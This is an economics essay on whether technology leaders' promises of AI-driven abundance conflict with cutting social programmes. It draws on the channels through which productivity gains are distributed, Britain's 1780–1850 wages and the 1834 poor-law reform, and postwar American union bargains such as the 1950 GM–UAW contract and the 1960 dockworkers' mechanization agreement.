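# Technology leaders, welfare and the promise of abundance from automation

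## What the apparent conflict is and how productivity gains reach people

In February 2025 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and then a White House adviser, called Social Security, the US public pension, "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time". Jacobson (2025) rated this charge of fraud false in *Is Social Security a Ponzi scheme?*. In April 2026 Musk proposed that the federal government send out cheques for a "universal HIGH INCOME", which he called the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*).

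Some technology leaders predict that AI and robots will make everyone rich but also want to shrink social programmes, meaning public schemes that pay cash or provide services such as health care. These two positions look contradictory, and they belong to a wider argument about who will receive the gains from automation. Some leaders oppose a basic income or new taxes on the wealthy, while others ask for cash payments, public ownership or higher taxes on people like themselves. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, argued that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged billionaires to back higher taxes on AI wealth.

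### The missing premise

A person can believe without contradiction that automation will bring abundance and that social programmes should shrink, because the first is a prediction about how much an economy can produce and the second is a view about what a government should do. The two views conflict only if one also assumes that the gains from automation can reach people solely through social programmes, because cutting the programmes would then cut people off from those gains.

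The added premise creates a conflict even if it holds for only some people. Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI and robotics were "the path to abundance for all", Fortune (2026) reported. This is a claim about distribution as well as output. If even one large group, such as people who lose their jobs and own no shares, can get the gains only through a public scheme, then a plan to cut such schemes conflicts with the promise of abundance for all. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends largely on which other routes a person expects the gains to take, and whether those routes reach people who have neither work nor wealth.

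### Four routes for one gain

Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. When it rises, the gain can reach people through higher wages, shorter hours, lower prices, income from capital (shares, machines, land and other assets that earn a return), or transfers and public services paid for by taxes.

A hypothetical firm with 100 workers sells 100,000 units a year at $100 each, for $10 million in revenue. It pays each worker $60,000, or $6 million in total, and its owners keep the other $4 million. (The example ignores materials and the cost of machines.) A new machine then doubles output per worker. If customers want no more units than before, the firm can make the same goods with 50 workers and $3 million less in wages. The gain is that $3 million, or the working time it used to buy.

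| Route | Jobs | Pay per worker | Price per unit | Owners' income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the machine | 100 | $60,000 | $100 | $4 million |
| Shorter hours | 100, at half the hours | $60,000 | $100 | $4 million |
| Higher wages | 50 | $120,000 | $100 | $4 million |
| Lower prices | 50 | $60,000 | $70 | $4 million |
| Ownership of capital | 50 | $60,000 | $100 | $7 million |
| Taxes with transfers | 50, plus 50 former workers who receive $60,000 each | $60,000 | $100 | $7 million before tax, $4 million after |

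The 50 people who lose their jobs keep their income only if the government taxes and transfers the gain. Under shorter hours, nobody loses a job. Higher wages benefit the 50 who stay. Lower prices benefit customers, at $30 a unit, and former workers share in that only if they buy the product. Profits reach former workers only if they own part of the firm. If each of the original 100 workers owned 1% of it, each would have had $100,000 a year before the machine ($60,000 in pay and $40,000 in profit). Afterwards, those who left would have $70,000 and those who stayed would have $130,000.

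The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1932) made the same comparison in *In Praise of Idleness*, using a pin factory. An invention lets the same men make twice as many pins, but the world does not need more pins, so everyone could work four hours a day instead of eight. Russell wrote that half the men lose their jobs and the other half keep overworking, although total leisure is the same either way.

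Russell chose pins because they were already so cheap that a lower price would hardly sell any more of them. For many other goods, a lower price does increase sales, which changes the result. If the firm cut its price to $50 and customers then bought twice as many units, revenue would again be $10 million, all 100 workers would keep their jobs at the old pay, and the owners would still have their $4 million. If a firm does lay off 50 people, other employers may hire them. The economy then has the old goods plus whatever those 50 produce next, which is how higher productivity makes a whole country richer.

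### How much has gone by each route

The usual yardstick for wages is the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. The version most often in the news covers US businesses outside farming, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* put it at a record low. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity in that sector rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), while the labour share fell 1.6% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of hourly output, so these figures imply that hourly pay rose only about 0.5% relative to the prices of what businesses sell, and that most of the year's productivity gain went somewhere other than pay.

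Workers' share also looks low on a broader measure, gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) noted that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of it. But not all of the rest goes to owners. DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, points out that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers wear and tear on buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents more goes in taxes before it reaches any household. Without those items, employees' pay was 68.3% of income in the second quarter of 2026, against about 69% in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s. This correction is fair, and it shows that capital does not take half. Labour's share is still nearly seven points below its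 1970s level, however, and on the same figures the income that clearly belongs to capital rose from about 13% in the late 1940s to 22.6%.

Little of the recent productivity gain in the United States has reached people as shorter working hours. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the average private-sector working week had barely changed from about 34 hours.

An average wage can also hide gains for some workers and losses for others. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, built a model with three groups of workers. People whose tasks AI can do, such as routine coders and translators, compete with it for work, so their wages fall as its price falls, and they end up poorer in absolute terms even though productivity rises. The wages of people who build AI rise faster than total output, because other employers have to bid against AI companies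 for them. The wages of doctors, teachers and others who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it rise in line with output.

The evidence that new technology lowers prices is strong, at least for the past. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American businesses kept only a small share of the benefit of new technology as profit between 1948 and 2001, and that most of it passed to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the innovators' share at about 2.2%. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, rejects Musk's cheques but accepts that AI will push prices down, as any technology that raises productivity would. Prices may fall less if AI companies face little competition. Nordhaus measured an average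 over half a century in which rivals could usually copy an innovation and undercut the innovator. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI keeps the price of AI high and slows its spread. Lower prices also help people less if they have little money to spend.

Ownership is currently the route that reaches the fewest people. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded stock more than 0.9. *Uneven Growth* argues that automation widens inequality by raising the return on wealth, and that wages at the bottom are then more likely to stagnate. Some of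 the profit never reaches a country's households. As *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) notes, firms may retain it, managers and suppliers may take it, or it may belong to foreign investors. The paper's model assumes that only 45% of the net gains from automation go to domestic households.

Transfers funded by taxes can reach anyone, including people with no job and no shares. Jackson and Kanik show that because total output grows, a government could in principle compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. If it only keeps displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, since a richer economy can cover a fixed sum more easily. For all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves. The model assumes that taxes on wages don't change how much people work, so it leaves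 out the effect that opponents of redistribution worry about most.

### People who lose their jobs

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) followed workers at Dutch firms that automated. Over five years the average worker lost 9% of one year's earnings, mainly through days without work, and older workers lost more. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that is $5,400 in total. The average includes both people who stayed and people who left, so some lost far more. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier draft of the paper, found that public benefits replaced only part of the loss and that automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs do.

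American figures for all kinds of job loss are worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* covers people who had held the lost job for at least three years; more than a third of them were not working at the time of the survey. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that in layoffs the bank Goldman Sachs linked to AI, workers aged 35 and over were hurt most and finding a job took about five weeks longer. Most people who lose a job find another, but some do not, and older workers are the least likely to find one.

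### Whether full automation would make the premise true

All of this evidence comes from economies that still need human labour. The best argument for the missing premise, from Trammell, concerns an economy that no longer needs it. Trammell argues that wages spread the gains in the past because machines needed people to run them. As owners bought more machines, each extra machine was worth less and each worker was worth more, so investment by the rich raised everyone else's pay. Once machines can do all the work, investment stops raising pay in this way, and the owners' share of income climbs towards 100%. A steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would then be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich became unusually generous. But Trammell adds that the labour share could rise if people remain indispensable for even some important goods and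 services.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion by splitting a country's disposable income into four parts. Leaving out foreign owners, their equation is:

Income = (1 − *a*) × capital income + (1 − *b*) × wages + (1 − *c*) × income from AI services + *T*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are tax rates and *T* is a transfer such as a basic income. Under full automation, the wage term shrinks towards zero as a share of the total. Most people own little capital and almost no AI, so they are left with *T* unless the government changes who owns the capital. Giving every citizen an ownership stake is called universal basic capital. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) classes it as "predistribution", since people receive the asset beforehand rather than a share of someone else's profit afterwards.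 So even under full automation, gains could reach people without cash programmes, though universal basic capital also needs a large public scheme.

Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the premise. He told Semafor, a news site, that mass unemployment from AI remains speculative and that people will move to other work as machines take over some tasks. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the same uncertainty by proposing direct payments that would begin automatically once economic indicators crossed set thresholds. The premise is therefore partly a forecast about technology, and it poses the greatest difficulty for people who predict the most automation. Anyone who predicts that machines will do all the work cannot expect productivity gains to reach people through wages, and lower prices do not help a person with no income.

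### Kinds of programme, and the difference from regulation

People who attack or defend "welfare" often have different schemes in mind. One type, social insurance, pays benefits that people earn through contributions. Social Security is the main American example. In 2025 employees paid 6.2% of their wages up to a ceiling of $176,100, and employers matched it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk calls Social Security ‘the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time’*). Today's workers fund today's pensions, so such a scheme depends on wages and would lose income if automation shrank the labour share.

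A means-tested benefit goes only to people below a set income or wealth. A universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every adult or citizen, regardless of income or work. Bourne estimated that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Public services such as schools and health care give people the service directly instead of money to buy it.

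Redistribution uses taxes and transfers to change who has income or wealth after markets have distributed it. Regulation changes what firms may do, and so what markets pay in the first place. In the example of the 100 workers, a law that halved the working week or capped the price at $70 would be regulation, and a $3 million tax whose revenue went to the former workers would be redistribution. Jackson and Kanik make the same distinction for an AI monopoly, where a government can cap the price or tax the profits and hand out the revenue. Someone may favour one and reject the other, so their opposition to regulating AI does not by itself show what they think about sharing its proceeds.

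### Possible explanations

Several explanations could account for a technology leader's position on redistribution, and more than one may hold for the same person:

- The person trusts markets to spread the gains through wages, prices and share ownership.
- The person prefers cash to agencies and services, perhaps as a UBI or as a negative income tax, a cash guarantee that shrinks gradually as earnings rise.
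- Cuts come now and payments later, because only future abundance will make generous payments affordable.
- The objection is to one particular tax, such as a wealth tax on what people own, and not to redistribution as such.
- Beliefs about deservingness, meaning whether recipients have earned help or need it through no fault of their own, decide which programmes the person will support.
- Material interest plays a part, since the person or the person's company would pay the tax or profit from the policy.
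- Fear of unrest makes some redistribution look cheaper than the alternative, which Amodei described to his fellow billionaires as a tax "designed by a mob".

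## Machines, wages and poor relief in Britain, 1780–1850

Britain was the first country in which machines took over much of the work of skilled craftsmen. Between about 1780 and 1850, output per worker rose more than most people's wages. In 1834 Parliament cut back public relief for people who were able to work. Some of the economists who praised machinery most warmly also campaigned for that cut, and they saw no contradiction in this. Historians have since checked many of their beliefs against wages, prices and parish accounts.

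### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) gave Engels' name to the decades when output grew but wages hardly did. Allen's figures are for real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the prices of what workers bought.

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
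| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per worker | +46% | +90% |
| Real wage | +12% | +123% |

Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%, and the share going to landowners as rent also fell. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. By 1900 labour's share had returned to about 60%.

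Allen explains both periods by a shortage of capital. The new techniques needed mills and engines, and the growing towns needed houses and streets. Employers could rarely substitute workers for equipment, or equipment for workers. Allen estimates that a 10% change in the relative cost of labour and capital changed the ratio in which employers used them by only about 2%. Better techniques therefore raised output only if investment kept pace. Capital was scarce at first, so its owners earned a high return.

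Workers on average saved nothing, which left investment to landlords and capitalists. Allen estimated how much they put in:

Investment as a share of national income = 0.138 × rents' share + 0.196 × profits' share

Allen's income shares imply that investment rose from 7.5% of national income in 1780, when rents took 21.4% and profits 23.3%, to 9.3% in 1840, when rents took 12.5% and profits 38.5%. Higher profits paid for more machines and houses. By mid-century Britain had built up the capital that the technology required, and from then on higher productivity raised wages.

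The model reproduces the timing of the pause in wage growth, although Allen fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860. Population growth contributes to the pause in the model. When Allen reran it with a constant population, wages roughly kept up with output, because no capital was needed to equip additional workers.

Allen concluded that wages could not have risen in line with productivity, because owners' incomes had to grow first to finance the investment. This is a serious historical argument for letting profits grow faster than wages while a new technology spreads. But it holds only if only the rich can invest, and Allen's model does not include a government that taxes profits to build houses and sewers.

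### The dispute over wages and shares

Nicholas Crafts found in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Allen's own price index gives a rise in real wages of 18% instead of 12%. These corrections cut the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages from 34 percentage points to 21.

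Other historians have estimated wages quite differently. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein challenged them in 1998 with much lower figures, which Allen later adapted. Gregory Clark's more recent estimate of the rise is again much higher. The table combines comparisons from Crafts and from *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson.

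| Real wage series | 1780–1840 | 1815–1851 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feinstein | +12% | +21% |
| Allen | +18% | +25% |
| Clark | +46.5% | +51% |

Feinstein and Clark give similar estimates of workers' money wages but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread. Clark thought bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves, so he calculated the price of bread from the price of wheat. Allen used recorded shop prices for a loaf whose quality the law fixed. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen because his index relies more on prices people actually paid, which seems the better practice. All three series show that real wages stagnated before 1815.

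Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf also point out in *Unreal wages?* that most wage series start from daily pay, although nobody knows how many days people worked. Using the pay of workers hired by the year, they found that the older series underestimate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. But they attribute growth to an "Industrious Revolution", so some of the extra income was probably payment for extra work.

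Crafts's main objection concerns labour's share. Measuring workers' share of output requires comparing their pay with the prices of what the country produced, while measuring their living standards requires comparing it with the prices of what they bought. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%. Pay rose by 39.8% relative to the prices of what the country produced, but by only 27.1% relative to the prices of what workers bought, because British manufactures such as cotton cloth fell in price faster than the goods workers lived on. Clothing took about 8% of a working family's budget and food nearly three quarters. Much of the cheap cloth went abroad, so foreign customers received part of the gain.

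On Crafts's figures, labour's share of income was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of income at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts also stresses that there was little growth to share, since output per worker rose by only about 16% in the 50 years to 1820.

This dispute is now part of the debate about AI. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) presents the period as an example of how machines can hurt workers. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the story of the pause "at best contested". "Contested" is a fair description of the national averages, but the evidence for one large trade is much clearer.

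### Handloom weavers and Luddites

Cotton is spun into yarn and then woven into cloth, and machines transformed spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a boom for the people who wove it by hand at home, and many former spinners took up weaving. In the good years before 1800, weavers may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

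The figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collected show what came next. Weekly pay is in old pence, of which 12 made a shilling.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Their weekly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 90,000 | 121 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 126,000 | 124 |

A weaver's weekly income bought on average 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Weavers who petitioned Parliament had a reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them reported the same decline. Factory workers did not gain either, since prices rose slightly faster than their pay.

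Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the power loom, a weaving machine that needed a factory, but judging by their own figures, it was probably not the only cause. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, by which time weavers' pay had more than halved. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so newcomers kept joining the trade even as pay fell. The power loom then removed any chance of recovery. By the mid-1820s, one boy with two of the machines could do up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home. Pay fell to 75 pence by 1830, and by 1850 only about 40,000 handloom weavers remained.

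Most handloom weavers had no better work to move to. Factories employed just 11,000 weavers in 1820, and mill owners preferred to hire women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised that weavers also stayed at home because they could choose their own hours and work among their families, which they would have had to give up in a mill.

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Their demands differed by region. Stocking knitters in the Midlands had used frames for generations, and objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship or used wide frames to make shoddy stockings. Yorkshire cloth finishers wanted employers to stop using machines that did their work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms. Weavers there had earlier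 asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, which the Commons rejected in 1808. Workers in these regions mostly wanted pay, hiring and quality to be regulated, and were not asking for relief payments. Parliament responded to the attacks in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew this view in a new chapter of his main book, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Workers often believed that machines harmed them, and Ricardo now wrote that this opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error".

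His example is an employer with a capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in food and other necessities that support the workers for a year. In a normal year the workers produce necessities worth £15,000. The employer keeps £13,000 for next year's wages and consumes £2,000 as profit. Then, for one year, he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The employer consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages.

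| | Before the machine | After the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Employer's yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The employer is as rich as before and has no reason to avoid using the machine, but he can now support fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo did not conclude that Britain should discourage machinery. He argued that cheaper goods would let owners save more, and their savings would eventually employ people again. If Britain held machines back, capital would move abroad and take all of its demand for labour with it.

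Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist, answered him in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830). He pointed out that the harm in the example comes from the cost of building the machine, not from its power to produce. Workers gain if the employer pays for the machine out of profits, or if it produces enough. Senior knew of no case in which machines had reduced a country's total output, and noted that the quantity of cotton cloth made for British buyers had nearly doubled in about ten years.

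Production rose sharply while the weavers suffered, so Senior was right about output and Ricardo's arithmetic does not describe their case. But Senior's conclusion that machines must raise the general level of wages or leave it unchanged was about all workers together. He assumed that a fall in one trade's wages would produce a matching rise in another's, and weavers with few other jobs within reach could not count on that.

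### Poor relief before 1834

English parishes had long supported their poor from a local tax on property. In May 1795, when bread was very expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire set a scale for topping up low earnings. When a standard large loaf cost 1 shilling, a working man was to have at least 3 shillings a week for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence each for his wife and every child. The amounts rose with the price of bread. Many other places in southern England adopted something similar.

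Under this scale a man with a wife and two children was entitled to 7 shillings and 6 pence. If a farmer paid him 6 shillings, the parish added 1 shilling and 6 pence. If the farmer paid only 5 shillings, the parish added 2 shillings and 6 pence. The labourer therefore lost nothing by accepting lower pay and gained nothing by earning more, unless his wage passed the guaranteed amount. The farmer could also leave his neighbours to pay part of his wage bill.

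In 1830 farm workers across southern England rioted and broke the threshing machines that had taken much of their winter work. The economist Nassau Senior blamed the poor laws for the unrest. In the preface to his lectures on wages, he based his whole position on the claim that wages depend on the fund available to support workers, divided by the number of workers. He thought that machines increase the fund, while poor-law allowances shrink it by weakening effort and raise the number of workers by paying more to larger families. He also thought labourers acquired the vices of a slave without the obedience when their pay depended on their needs and not on the value of their work.

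Senior could thus praise machinery and attack poor relief without contradicting himself, because he expected the gains from machinery to reach workers through wages and cheaper goods. He admitted that the power loom, which he considered one of the century's greatest benefits to working people, had ruined the hand-weavers "without fault, without even improvidence". He proposed using public money to pay for the poor, including those displaced by machines, to emigrate at about £12 each. Sending a million people would cost £12 million, roughly what Britain spent on three months of war.

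### The 1834 report and the workhouse

The government appointed a royal commission on the poor laws in 1832. Senior and Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer and former secretary to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, wrote most of its report. They argued that allowances encouraged employers to cut wages, since the parish would make up the difference, and took away labourers' reasons to work hard, save or delay marriage. They also argued that good workers suffered because farmers preferred to hire men whose wages the parish partly paid.

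Their solution was to offer able-bodied people relief only inside a workhouse, and to make life there less attractive than the poorest independent labourer's. The rule was meant to spare officials from judging who deserved help, since only people with no alternative would accept such terms and entering the workhouse would therefore prove their need.

Parliament adopted the main ideas in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 and created a central commission, with Chadwick as its secretary, to carry them out. Spending on relief fell by about a third within three years, which benefited those who paid the local tax. The workhouse rule never applied everywhere, and most recipients, many of them old or sick, continued to get help at home. Northern factory towns strongly resisted the rule. A slump there could put thousands of people out of work for a few months, far more than a workhouse could hold.

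### Opposition to factory laws

Enthusiasm for machines also went with opposition to limits on working hours. The Scottish chemist Andrew Ure wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that the most perfect manufacture "dispenses entirely with manual labour". He complained that people accused science of helping rich capitalists to harass the poor. He opposed factory legislation as harmful to trade and to the families who depended on it.

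Senior's *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837) gave a more exact argument against a proposed ten-hour day. He imagined a mill with a capital of £100,000 and yearly sales of £115,000. The mill ran for 23 half-hours a day, so each half-hour accounted for £5,000 of those sales. The first 20 half-hours replaced the £100,000, one more covered wear and tear, and the last two earned the £10,000 of profit. Senior concluded that if Parliament shortened the day by an hour, the profit would vanish and foreign competitors would take the trade. He added that the work was so light that long hours did little harm, although he accepted the existing eight-hour limit for children.

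The economist Bradford DeLong (1986), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, calls this an analytical blunder. A mill that runs fewer hours also uses less cotton and coal and pays less in piece wages. If those costs fall in proportion to output, the mill still makes a profit of about £8,700 after the cut in hours on Senior's own numbers, rather than none. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours' work a day. Employment in cotton factories then grew from 277,000 that year to 379,000 in 1856.

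### Later tests of the 1834 claims

The economist Mark Blaug re-examined the case against the old poor law in two articles published in 1963 and 1964. He compared counties that used allowances with others and found no good evidence that allowances had pushed wages down or made farm workers less productive. Allowances were common in grain-growing areas where pay was already low and winter work scarce. Blaug concluded that low pay had led to the allowances, and that the commissioners had mistaken the effect for the cause. He then tabulated the answers that parishes had sent to the commission, which Senior and Chadwick had never properly analysed, and found that by 1832 most parishes no longer topped up ordinary wages, though many still helped large families.

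George Boyer, another economist, studied individual southern parishes in a 1990 book. In his account, farmers who dominated parish government used relief to keep workers nearby through the winter so they would be available for the harvest. Taxpayers who hired no labour shared the cost. This supports the complaint that relief subsidised employers, but it does not show that relief created the poverty. Boyer also found higher birth rates where parishes paid child allowances, which supports Senior's argument about families.

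In a 2019 paper, Gregory Clark, whose wage series is the most optimistic, and Marianne Page found no significant effect on economic performance from the cuts to poor relief after 1834. If the commissioners had been right about the damage relief did, the cuts should have brought visible gains.

Allen notes in passing that the Speenhamland system gave men a reason to stay in the countryside and reduced migration to the towns, which gives some support to one complaint about it. The complaint that it made labourers idle is harder to settle, because nobody recorded how hard the same labourers worked with and without an allowance. The evidence for it is still largely what employers and magistrates told the commission.

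### Why wages rose later

Allen explains the rise in wages without relying on unions or votes. In his account, the high profits of the early decades funded investment until there was enough capital for productivity gains to reach workers, with some help from cheap American grain and emigration.

Acemoglu and Johnson think investment and rising output are not enough to raise wages. Machines that only replace workers can raise average output while reducing what an employer gains from hiring one more person, which sets the demand for labour. Wages rise reliably when technology also creates new tasks. Railways and heavy industry created them from the 1830s, and later factories needed people for design, repair and clerical work. Workers also need the power to claim a share. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together but tolerated agreements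 among employers. In 1819 troops broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them angry about weavers' pay.

The timing of the recovery's start fits Allen's explanation better. Real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, perhaps because the elite feared revolt, and unions gained secure legal standing only in 1871. The creation of new tasks also fits the early timing. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families, which grew in number with new kinds of work, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Votes and unions more plausibly help explain wage growth after 1860, when wages grew by 1.6% a year, output per worker grew by only 1.0%, and Allen's model fits less closely.

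Nearly all of this later gain reached people through pay and prices, decades before Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908. People who trust markets to spread the benefits of technology can fairly cite this gain as evidence. But a weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 64 by 1850, so the recovery came in time for the weaver's children and grandchildren. Until then, the main public support was the poor relief that Parliament cut in 1834.

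## American wage bargains after 1950 and the gap that opened after 1973

British wages took decades to catch up with output, a delay that Allen named Engels' pause. In the United States, General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers (UAW) tried to prevent such a delay by contract. In May 1950 they agreed that pay would rise every year as technology improved. *Fortune* magazine called the deal the "Treaty of Detroit", according to *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*. Until the early 1970s American pay rose almost as fast as productivity. Then most workers' pay fell behind, and economists still disagree about how far and why.

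### What GM and the union agreed

The union first asked for pensions of $125 a month, insurance and 9 cents more an hour, a package worth 31 cents an hour. It also wanted to drop the cost-of-living clause in its 1948 contract (Crowther and Nolan, Monthly Labor Review, August 1950). GM made two offers, and the socialist writer Widick (1950) described how readily the union's leaders took the five-year one, which kept the clause. Emil Mazey, the union's secretary-treasurer, told members that their pay would follow if prices soared and that they would still get a raise each year in a depression.

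The annual raise added 4 cents an hour to every GM worker's pay each May from 1950 to 1954. In the contract, both sides accepted that living standards depend on "technological progress, better tools, methods, processes and equipment" and on cooperation with such progress. The raise was a fixed sum, so it did not depend on GM's own productivity or profits. When the federal government considered a wage freeze during the Korean War, the union's president, Walter Reuther, had to defend the raise. He told officials that it was "more for more", not "more for the same".

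Under the cost-of-living clause, GM adjusted pay every three months by 1 cent for each change of 1.14 points in the official index of consumer prices. Pay could also go down, though never below the basic rate. Over a year the formula was therefore:

New hourly wage = old wage + 4 cents + 1 cent × (rise in the price index ÷ 1.14)

The Korean War began a month after the contract, and prices jumped. IUE-CIO News (1951), an electrical workers' union paper, listed the wage changes at GM quarter by quarter. The table applies them to a worker who earned $1.71 before the contract. That starting wage is consistent with Reuther's *Report to the Membership* (1951), whose holiday pay figures imply an industry average of about $1.83 by the end of 1950.

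| Date | Reason | Increase | Hourly wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1950 | Annual raise | 4 cents | $1.75 |
| September 1950 | Cost of living | 5 cents | $1.80 |
| December 1950 | Cost of living | 3 cents | $1.83 |
| March 1951 | Cost of living | 5 cents | $1.88 |

The 13 cents for the cost of living correspond to a rise of about 15 points in the index, from about 167 in the spring of 1950, or roughly 9%. This worker needed about 15 cents to keep up with prices, 2 more than the cost-of-living increase provided, so about 2 of the 17 cents were a real gain, or 1%. A flat sum in cents protected low-paid workers better, and it fully covered anyone earning less than about $1.46 an hour. Even a 1% gain was good for that year, since average real pay for production workers across the country fell by about 2% over the same months, based on figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay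 Gap* (2026).

GM also agreed to pay for pensions. A worker who retired at 65 after 25 years received $100 a month, including Social Security. GM itself paid $1.50 a month for each year of service, up to 30 years, which came to $37.50 of that $100. Workers with 10 to 25 years got $4 a month for each year, again including Social Security, and those with fewer than 10 got nothing from the company. GM also paid half the premiums for hospital and surgical insurance, according to MotorCities, a heritage organisation in Detroit. Reuther valued the whole package at 35 cents an hour by the fifth year, or $700 a year for someone working 2,000 hours. The five annual raises made up 20 of those 35 cents.

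In return GM got five years without strikes over the contract, and neither side could reopen it. This was valuable to GM, which had lost almost four months of production to a strike in 1945–46. GM also kept control of its factories. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), a history and politics blog, recounts that Reuther had wanted the union to have a say in production decisions and access to the company's books, but gave up both demands in exchange for money. Daniel Bell, then *Fortune*'s labour editor, thought GM might have paid a billion dollars for peace but had got a bargain, because it could now plan production and investment years ahead.

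In 1953 the union persuaded GM to reopen the five-year contract, and the annual raise went up to 5 cents. Other unions copied the 1950 terms, and even many employers without unions felt pressure to nearly match them, according to Moberg's *Treaty of Detroit Repealed*.

### The dockworkers' price for machines

The West Coast dockworkers had more control over their work than the car workers. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had built up rules that limited the weight of each load, fixed the number of men in a gang and sometimes required them to handle the same cargo twice. These rules preserved jobs by keeping productivity down. The dockworkers decided to set a price for accepting mechanization, rather than try to stop employers from using certain machines as the Luddites had.

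Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. For each machine they brought into a ship's hold, they could take out one man, as long as at least four stayed. They could not give any individual an onerous workload, but both sides agreed that higher output from better machines did not count as a speed-up.

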